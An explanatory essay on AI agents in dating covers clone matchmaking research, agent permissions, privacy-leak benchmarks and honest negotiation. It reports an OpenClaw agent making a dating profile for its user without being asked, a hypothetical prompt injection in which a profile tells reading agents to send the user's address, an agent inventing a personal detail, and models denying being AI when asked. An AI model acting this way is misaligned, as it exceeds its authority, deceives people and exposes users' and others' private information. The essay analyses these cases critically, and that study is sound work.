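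The questionnaires predicted 4–18% of the variation in how much people desired their dates in general, and 7–27% of the variation in how much their dates desired them. The largest part of the variation was desire for a particular person beyond those general tendencies, and the questionnaires predicted essentially none of it. Several of the models did worse than guessing the average for every pair. When the researchers trained a model on the 2005 students and tested it on the 2007 students, the correlation between predicted and actual desire for a particular person was −0.06 for men and 0.02 for women.

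The method explained 16–29% of the desire for a particular person when it was given people's impressions from just after each date, so it was not simply too weak to find anything. A feeling of chemistry was the best predictor. The percentages are probably a little high, because people reported their impressions alongside the desire those impressions were meant to predict. Still, four minutes together made it possible to measure something that could not be found from the answers to more than 100 questions.

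Later research suggests that one person's particular liking for another also lasts. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* (Baxter, Maxwell and colleagues, 2022) combined three speed-dating studies that had followed people up afterwards. People who liked someone more than that person's general popularity would predict were more likely to get in touch, spend time together and still be interested later. Popularity was a somewhat stronger predictor overall. *A Critical Review of the Literature* summarises a study by Eastwick and colleagues that followed 208 single people and their 1,065 potential partners for seven months. What people thought about a specific partner explained more of their romantic interest than their own personality and other individual traits did.

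A clone might still be able to find compatibility in advance. The students were about 19 or 20 and fairly alike, so the study could not detect much of people's tendency to pair up by age, religion or class. Joel and colleagues also allow that desire might depend on a great many tiny combinations of traits, which would take many thousands of participants to detect. A language model has learned a great deal about people, and a message archive contains jokes and habits that no questionnaire covers. But a clone that starts from a questionnaire has no other information about Ana and Ben, and inventing a conversation between them does not add any.

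Language models can reliably agree on who is attractive. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) had 34 models rate 12 invented profiles three times each. Each model's ratings were stable from one run to the next, and the models largely ranked the profiles in the same order. The task was fairly easy, since the researchers had designed the profiles to be attractive, mixed or unattractive. Even so, a matchmaker that relied on such ratings could recommend the same few people to many users.

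### Many clones or a few dates

If clones capture compatibility with some error, a platform might hope to compensate by searching a very large pool. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out when this would succeed.

The model represents each person as a point in a space with *k* dimensions, one for each trait, such as punctuality or style of humour. It places Ana at the origin and draws everyone else's position independently and uniformly from the unit ball, the set of points within distance 1 of her. Ana wants someone similar, so her payoff falls as the true distance to her match increases.

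A clone's position on each trait is its owner's true position plus an error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The errors are independent across traits, people and simulated dates, so Ana's clone varies from one date to the next. Liang shows that the results also hold if her clone stays the same across dates.

Ana can search for a match in two ways. She can meet *m* random people, see exactly how close each is to her, and choose the closest. Or a platform can compare her clone with the clones of *n* people and match her with the person whose clone is nearest to hers. In both cases, the measure of success is her real distance from the person she ends up with.

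Liang proves that, for any number of traits and any amount of error, some finite number of dates gives Ana a better match on average than the platform does, however many clones it searches. If there are enough traits, two dates suffice.

An example with a single trait shows why. Suppose the trait is how far ahead people like to plan, on a scale from −1 to 1, with Ana at 0, and each clone's error has a standard deviation of σ = 0.05. The closest of *m* random dates is on average 1/(*m* + 1) away from her, which is 1/2 for one date and 1/3 for two. The platform does best with an unlimited pool, where it can find someone whose clone matches Ana's exactly. The two people can still differ, because the errors in their clones can cancel out the real gap between them. The difference between two errors has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.05, or about 0.071, and an average size of about 0.056, so Ana's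 match is on average about 0.056 away from her.

| How Ana searches | Average distance to her match |
|---|---|
| 2 dates | 0.3333 |
| 16 dates | 0.0588 |
| Unlimited clones | 0.0564 |
| 17 dates | 0.0556 |

A larger pool cannot reduce the 0.0564. It contains more people whose clones look perfect, but the platform cannot tell which of them really are close to Ana and which only look close because of errors in their clones. If better clones cut σ in half, to 0.025, it would take 35 dates to beat the platform instead of 17. Few people want to go on even 17 dates, so the platform is very useful in this example, even though its value is limited.

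With many traits, the clones' errors add up, and random people in a high-dimensional ball are nearly all close to distance 1 from Ana. Hardly anyone is nearby, and the clone that looks nearest does so mostly because of its errors. A random person is on average *k*/(*k* + 1) away, and choosing the better of two dates reduces this by *k*/((2*k* + 1)(*k* + 1)), or roughly 1/(2*k*). The platform's improvement on a random person shrinks faster than 1/*k*, so with enough traits, choosing the better of two dates helps more than screening all the clones.

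In Liang's simulation with 10,000 clones, two dates produced a closer match than the platform once there were about 150 traits. (The caption gives a variance of 0.05, but the one-trait result fits a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the example above.) At 150 traits, the average distance was 0.9902 after two dates and 0.9903 with the platform, compared with 0.9934 for one random person. Ana would hardly notice these differences. The crossover also depends on the size of the pool. With an unlimited pool and the same level of error, Liang's formula puts it nearer 600 traits. The theorem's main lesson is that neither kind of search gets far if compatibility depends on very many unrelated traits, rather than that people should go on exactly two dates.

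An error of 0.05 is optimistic, because Peng and colleagues' twins correlated only weakly with their owners. In the one-trait model, a correlation of 0.20 would mean a σ of about 2.8, and two dates would then work better than any number of clones, even without extra traits. This conversion is rough, because people's own survey answers are noisy and the 0.20 covers many different outcomes.

### What the model leaves out

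Assuming that Ana learns exactly how compatible she is with everyone she meets favors meeting in person as much as possible. Baxter and colleagues found that first impressions carry information, but people also fall for someone on a first date and later regret it. If Ana sometimes misjudged compatibility too, she would need more dates to do better than the platform.

The main model also leaves out the expense and effort of dating. In an extension, Liang finds that Ana should still search in person if joining the platform is at least as burdensome as meeting two people. For someone who finds first dates exhausting, a monthly subscription may well be less of a burden than two dates.

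The result about two dates also assumes that many traits matter equally and that none can be predicted from the others. If Ana mostly cares whether Ben wants children and lives nearby, few traits matter and a computer can solve much of the problem. But ordinary filters can do that without clones.

Other assumptions help the platform. The platform measures the distance between two clones perfectly, whereas a real system has to infer compatibility from a transcript. The clones' errors average out to zero, but clones that share a language model may all start to sound like the same cheerful, well-spoken person. Ben also can't turn Ana down. Liang expects that the platform would often do worse if Ben could, because Ben would have a large pool to choose from too.

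The evidence is mixed on whether similarity makes a good match. *Polar Similars* (Levy, Markell and Cerf, 2019), which has a co-author from Hinge, analysed more than 421 million potential matches on a dating app. People who were similar on nearly any characteristic were more likely to exchange contact details, although introverts seldom did so with other introverts. But research reviewed by Joel and colleagues found almost no link between similarity and attraction once people had met face to face. Similarity may make a first date more likely without making it much more enjoyable. The model can also handle some other preferences, including a preference for opposites, if the scale for each trait puts the most attractive value at the centre.

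Wolfe Herd's concierge would combine the two methods by having the clones pick three people for Ana to meet. This would work very well with one trait. Liang conjectures that with very many traits, the three would be little better than random strangers, and Ana would do better to meet four people she found herself.

The last part of the paper looks at how the accuracy of clones affects who gets chosen. Accuracy varies because some people give a platform years of posts and messages, and others give it almost nothing. Liang divides people into two equal-sized groups that differ only in how accurate their clones are. If Ana is in the group with accurate clones and the pool is very large, her match is more likely to come from that group too. With 100 traits and clones that are twice as noisy in the other group (σ of 0.10 instead of 0.05), the formula gives a probability of about 93%. Ana benefits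 because she can trust the accurate clones more. But if Ben shares little because he values his privacy, he may rarely come up as anyone's match, and he would have no way of knowing why.

### Clone dating in practice

Volar offered clone screening to the public from 2023 to 2024. *Are AI Clones the Future of Dating?*, a reporter's first-hand account from that period, describes conversations that seldom got beyond small talk. One clone said San Francisco was on its travel list, and the reporter's clone replied that it loved to travel and had most recently been to Japan. The reporter found the exchanges disappointingly formal and learned little about the people behind the clones. Coaching apps, which help with messages and profiles, seemed more promising to the reporter.

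One person's experience cannot show how often clones found good matches, and start-ups close for many reasons besides a bad idea. But the small talk fits the research on digital twins. Many people like to travel, so a clone that mentions it is believable without helping Ana choose. Two sycophantic chatbots may also have a friendly conversation even if their owners would have little to say to each other.

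Pixel Societies took up the idea again in 2026 and extended it beyond dating, with agents that interact on users' behalf to find compatible friends and colleagues as well as partners. *Can AI improve your dating life?* (Hindi, 2026) summarises Wired's report on the trend. Nicole Ellison, who studies computer-mediated communication at the University of Michigan, explained the demand to Wired by saying that "online dating and matchmaking are a form of labor". That would make agents attractive even if they chose no better than chance, because they would save people the work of choosing, so it is hard to judge the agents by their popularity. Friends and colleagues may be easier to match than partners, because a shared interest matters more between two people who want to play chess or start a company.

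Amata, the New York matchmaker, focuses more on getting people to a real date. Axios reports that it temporarily withholds new matches from anyone who cancels two dates in a row. If Ana can find out whether she likes Ben only by meeting him, making the meeting easier may help her more than simulating it.

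## What an agent may do and share with a user's access

To arrange a dinner with Ben, Ana's agent needs access to her accounts. She might connect it to her calendar, email and dating app, which would also let it do many things she never had in mind. It could also read far more about her and Ben than it needs to plan the dinner.

### What happened on MoltMatch

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created in November 2025. It connects a language model to its user's applications, so it can manage a calendar, shop online or send messages through WhatsApp, as Ma describes in *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* (2026). By May 2026 its code had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), though people can star a project without using it.

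One early user was Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California. The news agency AFP reported his case in February 2026, in a story The Star ran as *Hot bots*. To explore what his agent could do, Luo told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. He then found that it had made him a profile on MoltMatch and was screening possible dates. The profile presented him as a man who builds people custom AI tools and takes them on midnight rides. Luo told AFP that he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am".

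AFP also found that the site's third most popular profile, "June Wu", which had nine matches, used photos of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. She told AFP that she felt very vulnerable because she had not given consent, and that she wanted the profile taken down.

Later retellings tend to merge the two stories. *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns*, a machine-written summary in the OECD's incident database, attributes a fake profile made from a real person's photos to OpenClaw itself. AFP's reporting doesn't support that. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told AFP that a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with Chong's photos. Chun said agents on the site could only swipe, match, message and tip. That is a little hard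 to reconcile with Luo's agent making a profile on its own, and AFP did not explain how the agent did so.

Luo had given his agent some permission, and the dispute is over how much. Read literally, "other platforms" includes a dating site for OpenClaw agents, so the agent did not clearly disobey him. But he had not asked it to look for a partner, describe him to strangers or judge them on his behalf. The harm to him was small, since he had no matches. A match would have had more reason to complain, because that person would have taken an interest in someone who did not know he was on the site.

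Chong's case is much worse, and probably has less to do with AI. If Chun is right, a person stole Chong's photos, as people did on dating sites long before agents existed, and the agent then ran the fake profile. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told AFP that it can be unclear whether an agent misbehaved because of poor design or because its user told it to. Luo's agent seems to have misbehaved because of poor design, while "June Wu" seems to have followed its user's instructions.

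### Why a request for help is not consent

Luo's agent guessed correctly that he was looking for love, but that doesn't justify looking on his behalf, because wanting something is different from deciding to do it. Ana would like to go out with Ben, but she would still be furious if her sister took her phone and asked him. The invitation would tell Ben something about her feelings, and she wanted to choose whether and when he learned it. It would also mislead him, even if every word in it were true, because he would assume Ana had decided to invite him.

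Nobody can list in advance everything an agent may do, and an agent that asked before opening each email would be useless. An agent can decide when to ask by considering whether the user could have foreseen the action when giving the instruction, and how much harm a wrong guess would do. Someone who says "join other platforms" just after mentioning a forum for bots can foresee the agent joining more forums. They are less likely to foresee a dating profile, which is also intimate and public, so a wrong guess there could do more harm. If Ana's agent books a restaurant table by mistake, she can cancel it, but if it tells Ben that she is falling for him, she can't make him forget it.

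People who install an autonomous agent want it to take initiative, and Luo was curious to see his do so. But OpenClaw users already talk to their agents in a chat window, so the agent could have asked him there whether he wanted a dating profile. The question would have taken Luo a few seconds to answer and left the decision with him.

What an agent can access is a poor guide to what it may do, because agents need so much access. Ma quotes a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that OpenClaw needs passwords, browser history and every file on the computer to work as designed. Someone who hands all this over to get help with a calendar has agreed to very little of what the agent can now do. However broad Ana's permission is, she can give it only for herself, so she cannot agree to the use of Ben's private messages or a stranger's photos.

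### Approvals, limits and revocation

The most cautious arrangement is for Ana to approve every action. This would have stopped the MoltMatch profile, but it requires attention, which is limited. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, people left most of the AI-written paragraphs unchanged, and they may be no more careful with an agent's twentieth request of the day.

Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*, measured how often an agent has to ask the user. They tested agents that handled a user's email, calendar and notes, and added a planning stage that could carry out a plan, block it or consult the user. They counted the task sequences that an agent completed at least half successfully without leaking anything, then counted again, treating anything the user had approved as acceptable.

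| Model | Steps on which it asked the user | Success without leaks | Success if approved sharing counts as acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 75% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25% | 68% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 70% | 98% |

The 98% is less impressive than it looks. A language model played the user and accepted most of what the agent proposed, and the figure is high largely because disclosures the user approved didn't count as leaks. A real person who had to answer a question at nine steps out of ten would probably stop reading the questions or do the errand without the agent.

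Standing limits take less of the user's attention because they are set once. Ana could decide that the agent may not open accounts, contact anyone she hasn't matched with or spend more than $40. These limits are most reliable when software enforces them. An agent without the password to her dating app cannot write to Ben, whatever it infers about her wishes, whereas a rule in its instructions works only if the model follows it. Limits on types of action are also crude. MoltMatch's four permitted actions included sending messages, which covers both greetings and declarations of love.

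Rules about who may know what are a promising alternative. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) gave agents sharing rules that depended on whether the recipient was close to the user, a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger. All eight models followed these rules almost perfectly. Dating complicates this because Ben starts as a stranger and may become close to Ana. Ana should decide when he moves to a closer category, since deciding how much to trust him is a large part of dating him.

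Revoking an agent's access is necessary, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Ana can change her passwords and disconnect the agent, which may take a while if it holds credentials for a dozen services, but she can't make Ben forget what he has read. A profile that the agent created may also stay up after she switches the agent off. Chong had no access to revoke because she had never given anyone any. She depended on the companies involved, and neither Nectar AI, which built the version of MoltMatch that had her photos, nor X responded to AFP's request for comment.

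For a dinner with Ben, Ana would probably do best to let the agent check her calendar and look up restaurants freely, but have it ask before sending him anything that revealed a new fact about her. She would also need a record of what it had done to know what to correct.

### Ben's messages and Ana's secrets

Suppose Ben tells Ana in a private message that his last relationship ended after his partner had a breakdown. Ana doesn't know how to reply, so she pastes the conversation into a chatbot. Ben's story wasn't exactly a secret, since he told it to someone he had never met, but he chose to share it with Ana and not with the technology company that now has it.

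The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of *contextual integrity* explains what may be wrong here. It treats privacy as a matter of whether information flows appropriately, rather than whether it stays secret. As Goel and Gurevych summarise the theory in *Capable but Careless* (2026), the norms of the setting where people share information govern who may receive it, in what form and for what purpose. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

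The theory describes each flow by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, or the terms on which it may be shared. When Ana pastes in the conversation, she is the sender and the chatbot's provider is the recipient. The information concerns Ben's love life and his former partner's mental health. Ben didn't state any terms, but he presumably told her so that she would know him better, and expected some discretion.

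Ana might have shown the message to her sister instead, and many people would think that normal. Her sister won't store the text on a server, and Ben can guess that friends and sisters see such messages. But her sister might mention the breakdown at a party, which the chatbot won't do. Whether using the chatbot is worse depends largely on how long the provider keeps the conversation and whether it trains models on it. Ben cannot check this, and Ana probably hasn't. She could leave out names and paraphrase the story, though the advice would be less useful. Following Liesel Sharabi's advice to give the chatbot both sides of the story would expose more of Ben's words.

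The theory is hard to apply here because it relies on norms, and people have not settled on any for sharing a date's messages with an agent. If nearly everyone starts pasting them in, that could become the norm. Even then, the practice would be acceptable under Nissenbaum's approach only if it served the purposes of dating as well as the old one did. People who are dating reveal themselves gradually and see how the other person responds. If Ben assumed that a company would read whatever he confided, he might confide less, and Ana would find it harder to get to know him.

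Information can also flow the other way, from Ana's accounts to Ben. Ana told her agent to avoid Thursday, and her calendar shows that she has a therapy appointment that day. The agent only has to tell Ben that Thursday doesn't suit her. If it adds the reason, it reveals something she may have wanted to tell him much later or not at all.

Wang and Jiang built a similar scenario. Alice has high blood pressure, can spend only $25 because of her student loans, and must leave by nine to take her medication. Her agent is planning a birthday dinner with Bob. It may tell him that she prefers lighter food and an early evening. Wang and Jiang count mentioning dietary restrictions "for health reasons" as a partial leak, and naming the condition or the loans as a full one. Facts can also reveal a lot in combination, such as a request for a cheap, early meal without much salt. A direct question from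 Bob raises a separate problem, because the agent must then protect Alice's privacy without lying to him.

### How often agents leak

An agent can leak private information without being attacked. The agents that Goel and Gurevych studied were cooperative but included more information than the task needed. Staab and colleagues saw the same in a small pilot with OpenClaw, where the agent leaked private information on 87 of 240 tasks. It completed 67 of those 87 tasks successfully, so its user would have had little reason to look more closely. In one case, when it sent out the itinerary for a family reunion, it told the family group and an outside vendor about health needs, a separation and a proposal.

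Their main test, PrivacyBench, contains 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences. New emails and appointments arrive between tasks, and each private fact has a hidden list of the people allowed to know it. Without added protection, six models leaked private facts on between 10.5% and 31.9% of tasks. The model with the lowest rate, Gemini 3.8 Flash, avoided leaks on 89.5% of tasks, but a sequence has about six tasks. If leaks were independent, it would complete about 51% of sequences (0.895⁶) without a leak, and it completed 53%. An agent that handled Ana's messages for a few weeks would have many more than six chances to leak something.

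Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested newer models on 936 tasks across applications such as Gmail, Google Calendar and WhatsApp. They paired each model with a framework, the software that connects it to its tools. These are six of their twelve combinations:

| Model and framework | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
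| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These results come from a stress test, so they don't imply that an agent would leak on a third of ordinary errands. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to invite oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that would make sense on its own. They also kept only the tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenClaw, had already leaked. The differences between agents are more informative than the leak rates themselves. The same Claude model's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so Ana can't judge her agent's discretion by its model alone.

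Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked least often in one benchmark and most often in the other, so a good score on one privacy test is weak evidence of how an agent will handle details of someone's love life. The different tasks may explain the reversal. PrivacyBench also used Gemini models to write its scenarios and judge the results, which could have favoured Google's agents.

On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of the personal preferences and 76.5% of the booking details that they should have protected, but only 17.1% of the credit card details. Models seem to have learned that card numbers are sensitive, but a dating agent mostly handles preferences and bookings. Ben may well be welcome to know that Ana likes ramen, but he doesn't need to know that she booked the same restaurant for two last Friday.

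### When two agents talk

If Ben has an agent too, Ana's secrets may reach it before they reach him. In one of Wang and Jiang's scenarios, two people's agents plan joint workouts. David has a heart condition, which his agent is allowed to describe only as a preference for moderate exercise, and Emma is secretly training for an Ironman triathlon. Without privacy instructions, the eight models leaked 14–29% of the private facts in conversations of this kind, and 21–30% when an agent dealt directly with another human. The rate was 40–67% when a user's own specialised agents had to work together, such as when a health agent briefed a social agent that then wrote to friends. A model may recognise an outsider more easily than it notices that a fact from one part of its user's life is being shared in another.

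Longer conversations give agents more chances to leak private facts about their users. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,410 combinations of two agents and a social task, giving each agent about 147 facts about its user. In the worst case, a small Qwen model revealed about 1.6% of the facts it should have withheld in a one-turn conversation and 4.9% over six turns. Two other models showed little or no increase. Most leaks happened in the first couple of turns, about when a dating agent would be introducing its user.

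Sharma and colleagues also found that models which shared more of what a task required leaked more, and they suggest that this tradeoff is built into current agents. However, they tested only fairly small open models. Among the larger models in Guo and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 both completed more than 95% of tasks, but Grok leaked at least twice as often. This shows that an agent can leak less without being less helpful, at least to some extent.

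An agent may be more likely to leak private information after another agent does. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a social network modelled on Moltbook, with 2,533 agents that each held a private profile of an invented human owner. Overall, 1.8% of replies leaked private information, but the rate was 12.8% for replies that followed a leaking reply and 1.6% for those that followed a clean one. Some of this gap probably comes from the topic, because threads about personal matters draw personal replies, and agents leaked far more in a forum for introductions than in technical ones. Still, a first conversation between Ana's agent and Ben's would resemble the introductions forum. People who are dating tell each other private things, so an agent that imitates them might respond to a story about Ben's divorce with one about Ana's.

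None of these tests include counterparts who try to extract information. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An agent that reads strangers' profiles and writes back to them has all three by design. A scammer could hide instructions in a profile that tell any agent reading it to send its user's address. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how manipulated text can lead an agent to retrieve details from another account while the task still looks ordinary to the user.

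### What reduces the leaks

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to respect privacy, but the results are inconsistent. In Staab and colleagues' test, a general instruction to do so changed the share of clean tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it made results worse for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sharma and colleagues cut leaks by about 60% on average with a more specific prompt, which told the agent to consider who was disclosing the information, who would receive it and what the task was. The two studies also used different models and tasks, but it makes sense that telling an agent what to check would help. On Priyanshu and colleagues' simulated network, an instruction not to disclose private information reduced the number of leaking posts from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

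More detailed instructions can make agents leak more. Wang and Jiang gave agents approved phrases to use in place of sensitive facts. Full disclosures fell sharply, but the overall leakage rate rose in conversations with other people or their agents. An agent that would have said nothing about Alice's diet now told Bob that she had "some health considerations", because it had an approved phrase for the subject. Wang and Jiang call this the *abstraction paradox*. They suggest that an agent should leave a subject out where silence would be natural.

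Staab and colleagues' planning stage does more than a prompt. Before the agent acts, the planner checks where each piece of information came from, what the recipient already knows, and what the recipient could infer. It then removes whatever the task doesn't need. This reduced the number of leaking tasks by 53–80%, but between 18% and 41% of sequences still contained at least one leak. The agents also did worse on their tasks, in some cases by a lot. DeepSeek V3.2's average task score fell from 0.90 to 0.72. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the only model Staab and colleagues examined in this detail, most of the failures brought no privacy gain, and the same may be true of DeepSeek. Planning also made each Gemini sequence take about four times as long.

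AirGapAgent, a 2024 design that Staab and colleagues describe, gives an agent only the data its task requires before it talks to anyone else, so it can't leak the rest. For Ana's dinner, the agent would get a list of free evenings instead of a calendar with the word "therapy" in it. The drawbacks are that someone has to decide beforehand what the task requires, and that the agent wouldn't know if the restaurant it chose was next door to her ex-husband's flat.

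### Bumble and the data behind an icebreaker

A dating company can also pass on its members' information without them pasting it anywhere. In December 2023 Bumble added AI Icebreakers to Bumble for Friends, the part of its app for finding friends. The feature used OpenAI's ChatGPT to suggest an opening message based on profile information. In June 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, complained about the feature to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a user, and set out its case in *Bumble's AI icebreakers are mainly breaking EU law* (2025).

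The dispute is mainly about consent. Bumble showed users a pop-up announcing that "AI breaks the ice", with a button marked "Okay". If they closed it without pressing the button, it reappeared the next time they opened the app. This looked like a request for consent, but when the complainant asked for her data, Bumble said it was relying on *legitimate interest*. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, that basis allows a company to use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. noyb argues that Bumble's reasons don't outweigh those interests, and that the pop-up gave users a false sense of control. The American digital rights group EFF made a similar criticism.

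noyb makes two further claims. The complainant's profile included her sexual orientation, which noyb says a company may process only with explicit consent. And Bumble gave her an incomplete answer about her data, only after several attempts, without naming the specific recipients. noyb asked the authority to stop the processing and suggested a fine.

The complaint is about profiles, so it won't directly settle what a company may do with Ben's private messages. But in the pop-up, Bumble promised questions to match other members' profiles, so Ana's request for an icebreaker could send Ben's details to OpenAI. Even if the button had given Ana a real choice, her "Okay" would not be Ben's consent. Ben wrote his profile for people who might want to meet him, so in terms of contextual integrity, software that helps one of them write to him is arguably close to the profile's purpose. noyb's case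 would look weaker if Bumble had asked Ben first and told him who would receive the data.

noyb's case page lists the complaint as pending, with submissions from Bumble in September 2025 and July 2026 and from noyb in August 2026. Regulators have acted on the least novel of its claims, the right to see one's data, in a separate case unrelated to AI. In November 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Tinder's operator €11 million over its handling of users' requests, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million*. Ben could use the same right to ask Bumble whether his profile had gone to OpenAI. If Ana had pasted it into ChatGPT herself, he would be unlikely to know there was anything to ask about.

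## Negotiating for the user while being honest with the counterpart

Once Ana and Ben both have agents, arranging dinner becomes a negotiation. Ana would like Friday at the ramen place by the canal, and Ben would like Saturday, nearer his flat. Their agents can trade times and places until something suits both, as two assistants would for a business lunch. They could also settle who pays, but if Ben's agent proposes splitting the bill, Ana may wonder whether he thinks of it as a date.

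People who are dating also negotiate how much to reveal, usually without calling it that. Ben mentions his divorce, and Ana then feels able to mention hers. Later they may negotiate whether to stop seeing other people. Relatives negotiate too, especially after a quarrel. Ana's sister might want an apology and a promise to arrive on time, while Ana wants her sister to stop criticising her in front of the family.

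Agents are much better suited to booking a restaurant than to making commitments or apologies. A table for two is equally good whoever booked it, but if two agents agree that Ana and Ben are exclusive, nothing changes until Ana and Ben promise it to each other. Ana's sister wants Ana to be sorry, and an agent can't be sorry for her, though it could find out whether her sister is ready to talk, and when.

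### Taking a side without deceiving

Ana's agent works for her, so it can argue for Friday without revealing that she would accept Saturday if Ben insisted. That is fair to Ben if he knows whose agent it is, and his own agent can do the same. But he could reasonably object if Ana's agent tried to make him believe something false, such as that she already has another invitation for Saturday.

Lawyers also have to represent one side honestly. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules forbids them to make false statements of material fact to other people, but they generally have no duty to volunteer facts that would help the other side. Under the rule's commentary, a misleading half-truth can count as a misrepresentation. But the settlement a client would accept ordinarily doesn't count as a material fact, because negotiators know not to rely on each other's statements about it.

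That last allowance fits dating badly, because Ben doesn't expect Ana to bluff about whether she is free on Saturday, let alone about whether she likes him. The rule on half-truths is much more relevant. If Ben asks whether Ana has eaten at the ramen place, the answer "she walks past it all the time" is true, but it could easily leave him thinking she has eaten there.

An agent can also deceive people when nobody wants it to. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of the company's employees, one employee offered a free day with her dog. In the discussion that followed, an agent blamed its late reply on being busy with "moving into my new place", a detail Claude had made up. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a human chatting online and had lost track of its role as an agent. The dog date went ahead, and colleagues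 can laugh about the invented move, but someone getting to know the user through a dating agent might believe such a detail and act on it.

### What developers tell their models about people like Ben

The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's rules come first, followed by those of the developer who built the app, and then the user's. Quoted text and the output of other software have no authority by default. Ben's messages would reach Ana's agent in one of these forms, so he couldn't give it orders. A scammer who hid instructions in a dating profile couldn't either, provided the model followed the rule.

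OpenAI also tells its models to consider the likely goals and preferences of third parties, such as Ben, when they interpret an instruction, and to favour approaches that cause little disruption to both users and non-users. If a user is having trouble with a peer, the model may suggest how to approach that person, but must never write to them on its own initiative. OpenAI lists deception among the high-risk activities that an agent may not undertake unless "applicable instructions" explicitly authorise it. On its own, this exception would let Ana authorise a lie to Ben if no higher rule forbade it.

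OpenAI replaced this edition in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address, and that the document is now organised around five values, including honesty and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty covers what a model knows and does, while care includes attending to the circumstances of the people its work affects, who here include Ben. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and here that intent is primarily Ana's.

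In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the two editions similar in philosophy and in practice, so the 2025 rules are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. An agent that speaks for someone in dating or a relationship will face many such cases.

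Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. It published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and says it wants Claude to meet "high standards of honesty" and to weigh the values at stake when avoiding harm. Lawfare explains that the constitution's values override all other instructions, including a user's. If so, Ana should not be able to make Claude lie to Ben by telling it to. It is harder to decide how much Claude should volunteer to him, and standards of honesty alone don't determine that.

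These documents describe the companies' aims, and models can fall short of them. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its models did not yet fully reflect it. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested the common expectation that a model will admit to being an AI when asked. They instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to play a human, then put five questions to each model 20 times, including "Are you a bot?" and a plea that it is unethical to use AI to deceive people. The models did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 replies. All three are older than the current documents. Newer models may do better, but Ben would be unwise to treat a denial as proof that he is talking to Ana.

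### When Ben's agent asks about someone else

Suppose Ana has also been on three dates with Tom, and they haven't promised each other anything. Before the agents settle on a restaurant, Ben's agent asks whether Ana is seeing anyone else.

If Ana's agent answers truthfully, Ben learns something he cares about and can decide whether he still wants to come. But Ana loses the chance to tell him in her own words when she is ready. The agent could also be wrong, since it may know about Tom only from three dinners in her calendar. Tom could be her cousin, or she might have ended things with him by phone last night. So the agent should answer only if Ana has told it the facts and agreed to share them with Ben.

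The agent could decline to answer, but how well this protects Ana depends on what other people's agents do. Suppose 30% of people at this stage are seeing someone else. If agents say "no" whenever that is true and decline otherwise, declining amounts to saying "yes". If agents also decline for half of the people who are seeing nobody else, a refusal raises Ben's estimate of the chance that Ana is seeing someone else from 30% to 46% (0.30 ÷ 0.65). If every agent declines every time, his estimate stays at 30%. To keep the answer private, an agent therefore has to decline even when the answer would please the other person. Ben then learns nothing, but he isn't misled, and he can ask Ana at dinner or decide not to go.

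Alternatively, the agent could tell Ben's agent that Ana answers questions like this herself, and pass the question to her. She might write, "I've been on a few dates with someone, nothing serious. Happy to talk about it on Friday." Ben gets an answer from the person who knows, in her own words. Ana has to deal with some of the awkwardness she hoped to avoid, and Ben may have to wait a day. The agent should refer the question to her whatever the answer is, for the same reason that refusals have to be routine. This seems the best choice here, but if the agent also referred every question about parking and peanuts, Ana would soon stop reading them.

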